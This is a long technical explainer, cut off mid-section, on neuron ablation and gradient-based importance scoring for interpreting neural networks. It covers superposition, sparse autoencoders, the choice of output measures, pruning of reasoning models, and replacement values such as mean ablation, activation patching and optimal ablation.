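# Neuron ablation and gradient back-propagation as tools for interpreting deep networks, and their limits

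## The forward pass, the backward pass and the two methods

An artificial neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a piece of text, into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic. The output depends on the network's weights, which are numbers that an automatic training procedure adjusts until the outputs fit a large body of examples. Engineers choose the network's layout and training data but not the individual weights, so they do not know in advance what any given part of the trained network contributes. In *Analyzing biological and artificial neural networks*, Barrett, Morcos and Macke (2018) give the example of AlexNet, an early and influential image classifier with 8 layers and 60 million parameters. All of these parameters can be inspected, but inspection alone explains very little. Millière and Buckner (2024) point out in *A Philosophical Introduction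 to Language Models* that one could write out an entire language model as a single giant formula and still have no useful explanation of its behaviour in a particular case.

Ablation and gradient scoring are two standard tools of interpretability research. In ablation, a researcher overwrites some internal value while the network runs and records how the output changes. In gradient scoring, the researcher uses calculus to compute how sensitive the output is to every internal value at once. Both methods produce importance scores, which are numbers for how much one part of the network affects a chosen measure of the output. Both also reuse computations already used to run and train networks.

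### Neurons, layers and transformers

A neuron takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function $f$ to the sum:

$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b)$$

The number $a$ is the neuron's activation on that input. It varies with the input, while the weights are fixed after training. A common choice for $f$ is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The nonlinearity is essential because any stack of linear layers is equivalent to a single linear layer.

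Neurons that take the same inputs in parallel form a layer, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. The digit classifier in Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, is a small example. It takes the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit as input and has two hidden layers, of 20 and 10 neurons, followed by an output layer with one neuron for each of the ten digits. The raw scores that such a network outputs are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

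Most current language models are transformers, which have a more elaborate layout. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. That vector is the starting state of the token's residual stream, a running total that passes through all the layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring in information from the streams of other tokens, usually earlier ones, and an MLP layer, a block of ordinary neurons that works on one token's stream at a time. Heads and MLP layers both take their input from the stream and add their output back to it. At the last token, the final state of the stream is therefore a sum:

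$$r_{\text{final}} = \text{embedding} + \sum \text{head outputs} + \sum \text{MLP outputs}$$

A final normalisation and a matrix called the unembedding convert this vector into logits, one for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax converts these into next-token probabilities. Later papers usually credit this description to Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. It is convenient for ablation because a researcher can remove one head's term from the sum. Removing that term also changes some of the others, because later heads and MLP layers take their input from the altered stream.

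Studies of language models often reduce the output to a single number, the logit difference. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) defines it as the logit of one token minus the logit of another, typically the right answer and a chosen wrong one. For the prompt "The capital of France is", it might be the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Berlin". Under the softmax, this difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities, so a difference of 2 makes "Paris" about 7.4 times as probable as "Berlin", whatever the other tokens' logits are.

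Here, a "unit" is any part of a network that researchers score or remove. It can be a single neuron, a channel (the neurons in an image network that apply the same filter at every position), an attention head, a whole layer, or a learned feature, meaning a pattern of activations that a researcher treats as one item.

### Training as a feedback loop

Training repeats four steps. In the forward pass, the network computes a prediction from an input, layer by layer. A loss function then measures how far the prediction is from the right answer. The backward pass computes each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. Finally, the training program adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

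The numbers are easy to follow in a network with one hidden neuron and no biases. If the weights are 2 and 3, the hidden neuron computes $h = \text{ReLU}(2x)$ and the output is $y = 3h$. For the input $x = 1$, the forward pass gives $h = 2$ and $y = 6$. If the correct output is 5, the squared-error loss is $(y - 5)^2 = 1$.

The backward pass starts from the loss, whose rate of change with respect to $y$ is $2(y - 5) = 2$. Since $y = 3h$, the gradient with respect to the second weight is $2h = 4$, and the gradient with respect to $h$ is $2 \times 3 = 6$. The ReLU has a slope of 1 here because its input is positive, so the gradient with respect to the first weight is $6x = 6$. This is the chain rule, applied from the output towards the input. Each step reuses the result of the previous step, so one backward pass computes the gradients for all the weights, whether there are two or many billions.

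With a step size of 0.01, one weight moves from 2 to 1.94 and the other from 3 to 2.96. The next forward pass on the same input gives about 5.74, and the loss falls from 1 to about 0.55. Training a real network repeats this process many times over different examples.

The backward pass also computed the gradient with respect to the activation $h$. Training uses this gradient only to compute the gradient with respect to the first weight. Gradient scoring keeps the gradients with respect to activations and discards the rest.

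### What each method takes from the loop

Neither method changes the trained weights. Ablation intervenes in the forward pass. In the example, the researcher runs the network on $x = 1$, replaces $h = 2$ with 0, and lets the computation continue. The output becomes $3 \times 0 = 0$, so removing $h$ lowers $y$ by 6. Other replacement values are possible, and the choice can change the result considerably. Meyes and colleagues did the equivalent by setting a neuron's incoming weights to zero, which forces the activation to zero because their digit classifier had no biases.

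Gradient scoring uses the backward pass, which researchers usually start from the output measure under study, here $y$, instead of the training loss. The gradient of $y$ with respect to $h$ is 3. Multiplying this by the activation gives $3 \times 2 = 6$, a score known as gradient times activation. It equals the ablation result and can be computed without removing anything.

The two results match because $y$ is linear in $h$, with a slope of 3 everywhere between 0 and 2. Suppose the last step were $y = \text{ReLU}(3h - 5)$. On the same input, $y$ is 1, and ablating $h$ lowers it to 0, a drop of 1. The slope at $h = 2$ is still 3, so gradient times activation still gives 6. The gradient is accurate only for small changes around $h = 2$, but ablation moves $h$ all the way to 0, and the slope is 0 once $h$ falls below $5/3$. Real networks contain many such changes in slope, so a gradient score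 is only an estimate of the effect of ablation, and it can be a poor one.

Researchers tolerate the estimate because it takes little computation. Ablating 10,000 neurons separately on one input takes 10,000 altered forward passes, plus the original one. Computing gradient times activation for all of them takes one forward pass and one backward pass.

### Lesions and the word "ablation"

The idea of learning what a part does by destroying it is much older than computers. In the nineteenth century, the French physician Marie Jean Pierre Flourens systematically lesioned the nervous systems of animals and observed which behaviours disappeared. *Neural Design Principles for Subjective Experience* credits him with a methodical way of finding the regions that a behaviour requires. The anatomist Franz Joseph Gall objected to this method, according to *Franz Joseph Gall on the Cerebellum*. He doubted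 that a surgeon could remove one part without disturbing its neighbours, and he denied that the loss of a function shows that the missing part was solely responsible for it.

Later disputes partly supported him. David Ferrier, working in England, placed the monkey's primary visual cortex in the parietal lobe because animals with lesions there had a blank stare and ran into objects. Hermann Munk, in Berlin, correctly placed it in the occipital lobe, at the back of the brain. *Using perturbations to identify the brain circuits underlying active vision* treats the episode as a warning about the technique. Neuroscientists now look for more than a single deficit. According to *Methods matter*, a primer on interference techniques in animals, they prize the double dissociation, in which damage to one area impairs function A and spares function B, while damage to another area does the reverse.

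Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, extended the term "ablation" to engineered systems in a 1970s tutorial on speech-understanding programs. Hütten, Hölken and colleagues (2025) report in *Detection Transformers Under the Knife* that he did so because the designers of a complex system often do not know how much each component contributes. Early neural-network researchers then disabled neurons at random and found that performance declined gradually instead of collapsing, which they called graceful degradation.

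The term has since acquired a second meaning that is easy to confuse with Newell's. Many machine-learning papers include an "ablation study", in which the developers retrain the system without some component to show that the component improves performance. Interpretability work instead ablates networks that have already been trained. The object detector DETR, which Hütten and colleagues studied, shows how different the two experiments can be. When DETR's designers removed every encoder block before training, average precision fell by 3.9 percentage points. Hütten and colleagues took a trained DETR and set a random half of the encoder's attention weights to zero. The score for how well its boxes fit the objects fell by 39 points, and the classification score fell by 29. These scores are not directly comparable with average precision, but a large gap is unsurprising, because a network trained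 without an encoder can adapt to its absence during training, while a finished network is not retrained after its weights are set to zero.

Gall's worry about inference applies fully to deep networks, but his practical worry hardly does, since a researcher can silence exactly one neuron, leave its neighbours intact and run the same input again.

### Three claims that studies run together

Ferrier correctly observed that monkeys with that lesion ran into things, but he was wrong to infer that the brain first processes vision in the damaged area just because damage there disturbed visual behaviour. Studies of neural networks make similar inferences, and it helps to distinguish three claims: that a unit matters, that it represents something in particular, and that the computation works in a certain way.

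Ablation most directly tests whether a unit matters. The digit classifier got 94.6% of test images right. Removing neuron 12 of the first hidden layer lowered its accuracy by 44.5 percentage points, while removing neuron 6 lowered it by only 1.4, so neuron 12 mattered far more on those images by that measure. Removing neuron 19 lowered accuracy by 11.6 points, mostly through errors on the digit 1, and Meyes and colleagues suggest that the neuron represents features distinct to that digit. They may be right, but the accuracy figures would be the same if the neuron responded to most digits and its contribution were decisive only for the 1s.

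What a neuron responds to is also a poor guide to how much it matters. Barrett and colleagues review experiments on image classifiers that measured how selectively each neuron responded to one class of image and how much accuracy fell without that neuron. The experiments found little relationship between the two. A later study looked at the class whose accuracy fell most, instead of overall accuracy, and found a weak correlation, with a magnitude of about 0.22. Some highly selective neurons were critical for a class, but many were unimportant.

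Following mainstream philosophical accounts, Millière and Buckner hold that a pattern of activations represents a feature only if the pattern carries information about the feature and influences behaviour in a way relevant to the task, and the network can get the feature wrong. Researchers often test for information with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict the feature from the activations. A successful probe shows only that the information is present. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond, where good enough instruments might recover the word from the ripples even though the pond does not represent it. Interventions such as ablation provide evidence that the network uses a pattern, but they do not by themselves identify what information the network uses.

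Knowing what a unit represents and what effect it has does not explain how the network gets from input to output. A full explanation also describes which units pass what to which others, and what each does with it. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) combines several kinds of evidence that agree about one such step. The model places digits in a grid of rows, columns and boxes, as in Sudoku, and the paper identifies attention heads that seem to keep track of particular regions. The attention pattern of one such head shows that it draws on earlier placements in the middle columns. Direct logit attribution, which multiplies a head's output by the unembedding matrix, shows what the head adds to each logit. The head lowers the scores of digits already present in its region and raises those of absent ones. The researchers also replaced heads' outputs with their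 averages. For the head assigned to columns 4 to 6, this raised the logits of illegal placements in the target region by 1.43 on average, while in a control comparison they fell by 0.17.

The ablation result alone would show that the head helps keep illegal digits out of those columns. The attention pattern and the logit attribution support a proposal about how it does so, but they cover only one head's direct effect on the output. Explaining the model's whole computation would also require tracing what earlier layers supply to that head and what later layers do with its output.

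## Choosing the units, the output measure and the inputs

Before scoring anything, anyone who plans an ablation or gradient study has to decide which parts of the network to treat as units, which number to read from the output, and which inputs to use. The Sudoku researchers, for example, scored whole attention heads, measured the logits of illegal placements, and ran the model on Sudoku grids. The same part of a network can turn out to be decisive under one set of choices and negligible under another.

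### From layers down to neurons

*The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (Mishra, 2026) examines four small language models, including DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, which has 28 layers, 336 attention heads and 250,880 MLP neurons. Ablating its layers one at a time takes only 28 runs per input and tends to produce large effects, but a layer does so many things that a large effect explains little. A neuron is a much more specific unit, but ablating it usually has a tiny effect. Heads fall in between. Each head in this model produces 128 numbers, which an output matrix then writes to the residual stream. Researchers can also ablate neurons in groups to get a larger effect, but dividing that effect among the neurons takes further assumptions.

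An MLP layer multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinearity, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. A researcher studying the layer's "neurons" can score either the activations just before the second matrix or the outputs just after it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, compared the two on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller than circuits built from outputs. They suggest that this is because the nonlinearity acts on each activation separately, which makes individual activations more likely to serve particular purposes, while nothing comparable distinguishes the individual output coordinates. Earlier comparisons between neurons and learned features had used the outputs, which made neurons look like worse units than they are.

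### Polysemantic neurons and superposition

Many neurons are hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated patterns. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. Under the superposition hypothesis, the usual explanation, a layer can represent more patterns than it has neurons by using a combination of neurons for each pattern instead of a single neuron.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three patterns. A dog produces the activations (1, 0), a car produces (0, 1), and printed text produces (0.7, 0.7). A neuron in the next layer detects text by computing

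$$\text{ReLU}(0.7a_1 + 0.7a_2 - 0.7)$$

Text gives 0.98 − 0.7 = 0.28, so the detector responds. A dog alone or a car alone gives 0.7 − 0.7 = 0, so it does not respond. An image with both a dog and a car gives 1.4 − 0.7 = 0.7, which is a false positive. The arrangement is therefore efficient as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together.

If a researcher sets the first neuron to zero, the network no longer detects the dog. It also misses the text, because 0.49 is below the detector's threshold. Car detection is unaffected. The neuron's average importance score would therefore be low on a test set consisting mostly of cars and high on one consisting of dogs and printed text. Neither score would show that the network uses the neuron to detect two different patterns.

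Neurons are still better than arbitrary units. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) tested this on the 256 channels of AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, using Network Dissection, a method that matches individual channels with visual concepts. It applied a random rotation, which replaces each channel with a mixture of all 256 and loses no information. The rotated layer had 80% fewer distinct concept detectors. Even if that layer has some superposition, its original channels match recognisable concepts far more often than random directions do.

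### Principal components

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) argue that neurons are the wrong units for AlexNet. They compared neurons with principal components, which are directions computed from a sample of a layer's activations. The first component is the direction along which the activations vary most. Each later component captures as much of the remaining variation as possible while staying at right angles to the earlier components. A component usually involves many neurons, so ablating it changes many activations at once.

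The comparison used two measures of completeness, or how fully a set of units accounts for what the layer does. One was the share of the activations' variance. In the first fully connected layer, Dey and colleagues needed 42 principal components to cover 80% of the variance, against 2,782 neurons. *Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks* (2018) describes this layer of AlexNet as having 4,096 neurons, so a reader would have to study about two thirds of them. Principal components were bound to do better on this measure because they are chosen to capture as much variance as possible, but the size of the gap means that the neurons' activations are strongly correlated.

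For the other measure, the researchers removed components one by one, from highest variance to lowest, and tracked accuracy on the ImageNet image collection, then did the same with neurons. In most layers, removing the top components reduced accuracy more than removing the top neurons. This measure is better evidence, because a direction can vary a lot without affecting the output. But the researchers also removed the neurons in order of variance, and ranking them by their individual effects on accuracy might have narrowed the gap.

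A user study with 22 participants tested whether people could make sense of the units. For each principal component or neuron, participants saw a row of images ordered along the unit's scale and a random shuffle of that row, and had to pick the ordered one. On average, they did better with principal components than with neurons in every layer. The differences were largest in the second convolutional layer and the first two fully connected layers.

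Principal components cannot fully resolve superposition because a layer cannot have more of them than it has neurons. The two-neuron example would have two components for three patterns, so at least one pattern would still lack its own unit.

### Sparse autoencoder features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) removes that limit. It is a small additional network, trained on the activations of one layer, that approximates each activation vector $x$ as a sum of learned directions:

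$$x \approx b + f_1d_1 + f_2d_2 + \dots + f_kd_k$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction and each $f_i$ is the strength of that feature on the current input. Training pushes most strengths to zero, so only a few features are active at a time. The number of features $k$ can exceed the number of neurons. Arora and colleagues used SAEs eight times as wide as the corresponding layers. To ablate feature $i$, a researcher subtracts $f_id_i$ from the activation vector.

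People find learned directions easier to recognise than neurons. In *Choosing the right basis for interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024) recruited 481 participants for three experiments on the image classifiers ResNet50 and VGG16. They obtained the directions by non-negative matrix factorisation, a method related to the SAE. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine contrasting ones, then chose which of two new images belonged with the first set. Participants could sometimes succeed just by seeing that one panel showed monkeys and the other did not, so the researchers matched the panels by subject in the later experiments. With that control, participants chose correctly 85.1% of the time for learned directions in ResNet50 and 76.2% for neurons, where guessing would give 50%. In VGG16 the figures were 81.5% and 77.1%.

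ResNet50 was significantly more interpretable than VGG16 when participants judged learned directions, but not when they judged neurons. Colin and colleagues also computed gradient-based importance scores for each neuron and its matching direction. In ResNet50, the scores of neurons and directions did not differ significantly, and in VGG16 the directions scored only slightly higher.

SAE features have their own problems. Their sum never reproduces the activations exactly, and the remaining error affects the output but has no interpretation. One concept can split into several narrower features, or a general feature can fail to activate where a more specific one has absorbed its role. Each new model, or new stage of training, needs its own SAEs. Arora and colleagues cite these problems as reasons to return to neurons, and with a better gradient method they needed only about 200 neurons for subject-verb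 agreement. Changing the granularity also doesn't always change the conclusions. The findings on necessity and specificity in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) held for neurons as well as for coarser components.

### Four measures of the same ablation

Logit difference can rank two units in the opposite order from accuracy, probability and loss. Suppose a model with a three-word vocabulary has to continue "The parents", and its logits are 5 for "are", 2 for "is" and 1 for "and", so it correctly predicts "are". Ablating unit X lowers the logits of both verbs by 4.5, while ablating unit Y lowers only that of "are", by 2.5. Unit Y matters more by the logit difference between the verbs, which stays at 3 without X but falls to 0.5 without Y. Unit X matters more by the other three measures, because ablating it makes the model predict "and" and reduces the probability of "are" to 0.37, compared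 with 0.55 when Y is ablated.

| Measure | Intact model | Without X | Without Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is "are" the top prediction? | yes | no | yes |
| Probability of "are" | 0.94 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| Loss on "are" | 0.07 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Logit of "are" minus logit of "is" | 3 | 3 | 0.5 |

Accuracy and logit difference each miss a function that the other detects. Accuracy shows the effect of X, which helps the model produce a verb at all, and logit difference shows the effect of Y, which helps it choose the plural.

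Accuracy changes only when the top prediction changes, so it misses any weakening that leaves the right answer in first place. It also counts a near miss and nonsense as equally wrong. Probability is more sensitive in the middle of its range but flattens near 0 and 1. With two candidate tokens, lowering the logit difference from 1 to −2 takes the right answer's probability from 73% to 12%. The same drop of 3, from 8 to 5, takes it only from 99.97% to 99.3%. Logit difference measures both drops as 3, so it suits studies of one specific choice, but it misses anything that shifts both tokens' logits equally.

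Loss here is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the correct token. Researchers usually average it over a whole text, and perplexity is the exponential of that average. The average covers more of the model's behaviour than the loss on one token, but it dilutes effects that occur in only a few places. Another option is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the full sets of next-token probabilities before and after an ablation. It would reflect both X and Y, but would not distinguish between them because it is a single number.

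### Reasoning models and the final answer

Mishra's single-author preprint on pruning, the permanent removal of parts of a model to make it smaller, describes in detail how an output measure went wrong. The four models in the study write out step-by-step reasoning (a chain of thought) before answering mathematics problems. To decide which attention heads to keep, Mishra replaced each head's output with its average and recorded how much the loss rose on a chosen set of tokens.

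The tokens of the final answer are a poor choice for the output measure when the model writes a chain of thought, because the chain normally states the answer before the final answer line and the model only has to copy it. In the distilled 1.5B model, which was trained on the output of a larger reasoning model, the loss on the answer tokens was 0.00065, equivalent to a probability of about 99.9%. Removing the chain of thought raised the loss by 1.65, which lowered the probability to about 19%. All four models showed this saturation. Because the loss was so small, the importance scores distinguished poorly between heads, and a single head held 97% of the total importance in the 1.5B model.

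Mishra then pruned the lowest-scoring heads and tested the models on grade-school word problems. With 40 of 336 heads removed from the distilled 1.5B model, accuracy was 27.6 percentage points lower when heads were scored by answer tokens than when they were scored by reasoning tokens (95% interval 18.8 to 37.3). With 44 heads removed from Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the difference was 32.2 points (26.4 to 38.6). Both differences appeared in all five random samples of scoring data. Part of the drop came from unusable answer formats, which accuracy alone does not distinguish from bad arithmetic. Only 56 to 64% of outputs had a usable format under answer-token pruning, compared with over 97% under reasoning-token pruning.

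The results for the two 7B models were inconclusive. One model lost 20.5 points and the other gained 1.1, but both intervals included zero, and Mishra used only three samples for each.

Saturation probably does not fully explain the loss from pruning. As a control, Mishra scored the answer tokens with the chain of thought removed, which avoids saturation. Pruning by these scores was just as bad, at 27.6 and 35.9 points worse than pruning by scores from the reasoning tokens. Mishra had also predicted that models whose importance was more concentrated in one head would lose more from pruning, but the results from the four models did not support this. The experiments do support scoring the reasoning tokens at 1.5B and on this kind of problem.

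Mishra also recommends judging pruned models by accuracy instead of perplexity, arguing that perplexity "barely moves" when accuracy collapses. The preprint's figures only partly support this. In the distilled 1.5B model, answer-token pruning raised the loss on reasoning tokens by 3.18, which multiplies perplexity by about 24. The two measures did disagree for the 7B instruct model, where answer-token pruning gave lower accuracy but also lower loss. However, that model's accuracy result was one of the two that were inconclusive.

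### Neurons too small to measure

In the same preprint, Mishra tested how finely importance can be divided among neurons. He ablated MLP neurons in the distilled 1.5B model, singly and in groups, and measured the change in average loss over the reasoning tokens. The median effect of a single neuron was 0.000024. A sham change no larger than the computer's rounding error changed the loss by about 0.0001, so most single-neuron effects were too small to distinguish from numerical noise.

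A split-half test checked whether the rankings were reproducible by computing importance scores on two separate halves of the data and correlating the two rankings. A correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The correlation was 0.059 for single neurons, 0.367 for groups of 30 and 0.781 for groups of 100, and it stayed above 0.8 for larger groups.

Mishra also compared each group's effect with the sum of its members' separate effects. Across 50 groups of 100 neurons, the sum was negative every time, but ablating the whole group raised the loss, a positive effect, in 45 cases. Mishra concludes that the effects of individual neurons cancel out. That may be true, but the sums are weak evidence for it. Most of the readings are smaller than the rounding error, and a slight bias shared by all of them would also make every sum negative. The neuron scores also relied on attribution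 patching, a gradient estimate that failed the study's own accuracy check for single neurons. The finding that groups of about 100 neurons give reproducible rankings does not depend on the cancellation argument.

Some neurons matter more than others. Ablating the top-scoring 1% of neurons, about 2,500, raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups raised it by at most 0.085. Mishra also tried to isolate neurons specific to reasoning by subtracting their importance on other text. Ablating the top 1% by this adjusted score raised the loss by only 0.42, so the adjustment made the selection worse.

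Other researchers report very small sets of decisive neurons. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) describes an 18-neuron circuit for subject-verb agreement, and *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) centres on a single "core neuron" behind a model's true-or-false verdicts. These results need not contradict Mishra's, because such studies look for the neurons with the largest effect on one answer, often measured by the logit difference between two tokens. Mishra's median describes a typical neuron's effect on a long text. With 128 solutions of 200 tokens each, a neuron that raised the loss by 2 on only one token would raise the average loss by about 0.00008, which is below the floor.

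*Sparse Transformer* (2026) found that a few neurons can be decisive in a model where most are negligible. A median of 12 selected neurons was enough to recover at least 95% of the probability of a target word, while removing 11 random neurons left that probability at about 99.8% of its original value. The model was purpose-built to be sparse, so these numbers may not carry over to ordinary models.

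Some neurons can also be decisive when the output is measured over long text. *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core* (2025) searches for the smallest set of neurons whose removal ruins a vision-language model's responses. It defines ruin by perplexity combined with a score for how well the text matches the image. Under any measure, the results depend on whether a study searches for extreme neurons or samples typical ones.

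### Which inputs, and how many

The choice of inputs can narrow a question as much as the choice of output measure. To study subject-verb agreement, Arora and colleagues used pairs such as "The parents" and "The parent", which differ only in number. Comparing the two phrases picks out units that respond to this difference and excludes those that respond the same way to both. They selected neurons using 300 pairs and evaluated them on 40 others, so that a neuron could not look important merely because it fitted the examples used to choose it.

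Some studies keep only the inputs on which a proposed mechanism already works. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) examines nine neurons for the plural "-s" on 100 prompts where the set had tested as both necessary and sufficient. This is sensible for studying each neuron's role, but it doesn't show how often the model relies on these neurons when it writes a plural.

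Averaging over unfiltered inputs creates the opposite problem, because it can make an active layer look unimportant. *Darkness Visible* (2026) sorts 204,800 tokens by the level of "consensus" among seven neurons in one MLP layer. The layer improved the model's predictions at some levels and worsened them at others, so an average over all the tokens would partly cancel these effects.

Results also depend on which inputs are sampled. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) extracted circuits under five input conditions, with three random draws for each, and kept only the core the circuits shared. This core retained 71.4% of the full circuits' accuracy in the smallest model, but only 13.7% in Pythia-1.4b. In Mishra's distilled 7B model, changing the scoring sample alone moved the estimated loss from answer-token pruning from −18.8 to +22.8 points, so a study that used only one of those samples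 could have reported either result.

For a reader to judge an importance score, a study has to report at least:

- the exact units, including the point in the layer and the token positions, and how many candidates the researchers searched;
- for learned features, how the researchers obtained them and how much of the activation they leave unexplained;
- the output measure and the tokens it covers, preferably with a second measure that has different blind spots;
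- the source of the inputs, any filtering, and whether the same inputs served for both selection and testing;
- the agreement between rankings from separate samples, the measurement floor, and the effect of removing random groups of the same size.

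## Removing units and reading the result

Once a researcher has chosen the units, the output measure and the inputs, an ablation study follows a fixed routine. For each unit, the researcher:

1. runs the network on an input and records the output measure, such as the logit difference;
2. runs the network again on the same input, but overwrites the unit's activation with a replacement value;
3. lets the later layers continue from the altered activation, and records the output measure again;
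4. subtracts the second figure from the first;
5. repeats this for every input and averages the differences;
6. compares the average with the effect of removing random units from the same layer, in the same number.

If $m(x)$ is the output measure on input $x$, and $m(x; u \leftarrow r)$ is the same measure with the value $r$ written into unit $u$, the first five steps compute

$$\text{effect}(u) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[m(x_i) - m(x_i; u \leftarrow r)\right]$$

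A positive effect means that the unit normally raises the measure, and a negative effect means that the unit lowers it. When the measure is a loss, researchers usually reverse the subtraction so that a positive number still means that removing the unit hurts performance.

All units can share the same clean passes, but each unit needs its own altered forward pass on each input. Scoring the 336 attention heads of Mishra's distilled 1.5B model on 500 inputs would take 500 clean passes and 168,000 altered ones. Scoring its 250,880 MLP neurons would take about 125 million altered passes. A program can save some time by storing the outputs of the layers before the unit, which the ablation does not change, but the number of altered passes stays the same.

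### The random-unit control

Removing any twenty units at once may disturb a network. A researcher who claims that a particular set matters therefore has to show that removing it has a larger effect than removing other sets of the same size. The usual way is to ablate many random sets of that size and see where the chosen set's effect falls among theirs.

In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed units from the fifth convolutional layer of a version of AlexNet trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. Each time, they chose the unit whose removal most reduced accuracy on one particular scene. After ten removals, accuracy on that scene had fallen by more than 40 percentage points on average. Removing random units made a negligible difference.

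The random units should come from the same layer as the chosen ones because ablation does more harm in some layers than in others. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, found that ablations in early layers did more harm than ablations in late layers in all three networks they tested. If the chosen units were in an early layer and the random ones were spread over the whole network, the chosen units could seem unusually important merely because of their layer.

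The control is less useful when removing a unit has a small effect. The unit may do nothing, another unit may compute the same thing, or later units may offset the loss by changing their contributions, which researchers call self-repair.

### What to write in place of the activation

Researchers use five main replacement values, and the effect of an ablation means something different under each.

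| Replacement value | What the researcher writes | What the change in output measures |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | The unit's whole contribution, including any part that is the same on every input |
| Mean | The unit's average activation over a dataset | The effect of this input's departure from the average |
| Resampling | The unit's activation on another input, drawn at random | The effect of substituting information about an unrelated input |
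| Activation patching | The unit's activation on a chosen second input | The unit's role in whatever distinguishes the two inputs |
| Optimal constant | The fixed value that does the least damage on average | The damage that no fixed value can avoid |

Suppose a unit feeds the output directly with a weight of 1. Its activation is 2.6 on the test input, 2.4 on another input, and 2.5 on average. Zero ablation lowers the output by 2.6, mean ablation by 0.1, and resampling from the other input by 0.2. Zero ablation therefore makes the unit look 26 times as important as mean ablation does, although only the replacement value differs.

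All of these figures are correct. The unit adds about 2.5 to the output whatever the input is, and its activation varies by only 0.1 either side of that. Zero ablation removes both the constant contribution and the variation, while mean ablation removes only the variation. Mean ablation therefore better suits a researcher studying how the network distinguishes one input from another, and zero ablation suits someone who plans to delete the unit without replacing it.

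Averaging the effects over inputs can also mislead, because opposite changes cancel. Mean ablation lowers the output by 0.1 on the first input and raises it by 0.1 on the second, so the average effect is zero. Resampling each input from the other changes the outputs by 0.2 in opposite directions, which also averages to zero. Researchers avoid this by averaging the absolute changes, or by using a measure such as the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is positive for a change in either direction.

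The result of mean ablation also depends on the dataset used to compute the average. If the answer to every prompt is a person's name, the average will include whatever the unit does to make the model produce a name, and ablation won't remove that contribution. Using an average over general text would remove much of it.

### Values that later layers have never met

Zero ablation can also disrupt the network in ways unrelated to what the unit contributes. Suppose a later neuron takes the example unit's activation $h$ and computes $\text{ReLU}(2 - h)$. On both inputs $h$ is above 2, so this neuron outputs zero. If $h$ stayed above 2 throughout training, the gradient for the neuron's outgoing weight was always zero, so the training data had no influence on that weight. Setting $h = 0$ makes the neuron output 2, and an essentially arbitrary weight passes that signal on. The measured effect then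 includes a disturbance that no real input would produce.

The mean is not always safer. Suppose a different unit has an activation of 0 on half the inputs and 4 on the other half, and the output is

$$\text{ReLU}(h) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(h - 2)$$

The output is 0 in both cases, so the unit makes no difference on real inputs. Mean ablation sets the unit to 2, a value it never takes, and the output rises to 2. Zero ablation and resampling correctly leave the output at 0.

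Morcos and colleagues compared ablating units to zero with ablating them to the mean in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Ablating to zero was significantly less damaging, likely because zero is an ordinary value for a ReLU unit. *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory* (Amjad, Liu and Geiger, 2018) reports that the opposite was occasionally true in simpler networks, but the difference was slight. The risk therefore depends on how close the replacement value is to the values the unit normally takes, given the activity in the rest of the network.

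Activation patching addresses this by replacing a unit's activation with the one it has on a second, closely similar input. A common test for language models uses prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, Mary handed an apple to", which GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, correctly completes with "John". To find out whether an attention head carries information about the names, a researcher runs the same sentence with other names, copies the head's activation from that run into the original run, and measures how the output changes. Because both prompts have the same structure, the later layers receive a value that fits the rest of the prompt.

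The method works only when there is a suitable second input, which is easy to find for names and dates but hard for a broad behaviour such as writing a coherent paragraph. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, add that the replacement value still depends on the original prompt, because the two prompts share so much. A head that only tracks the position of the second name would therefore keep its information and score close to zero, even if the model needed it.

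### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson looked for a replacement value that would not require a hand-made second input. They distinguish two ways an ablation can harm a model's predictions. Deletion is the loss of the information about the input that the unit normally supplies. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value itself, which may make later layers treat the input as a different one or may conflict with what other units supply. They argue that a measure of importance should count deletion and as little spoofing as possible.

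Their solution is to search for the constant that does the least harm. For a unit $u$ and a set of inputs $D$, it is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[L\big(M(x; u \leftarrow a),\, M(x)\big)\right]$$

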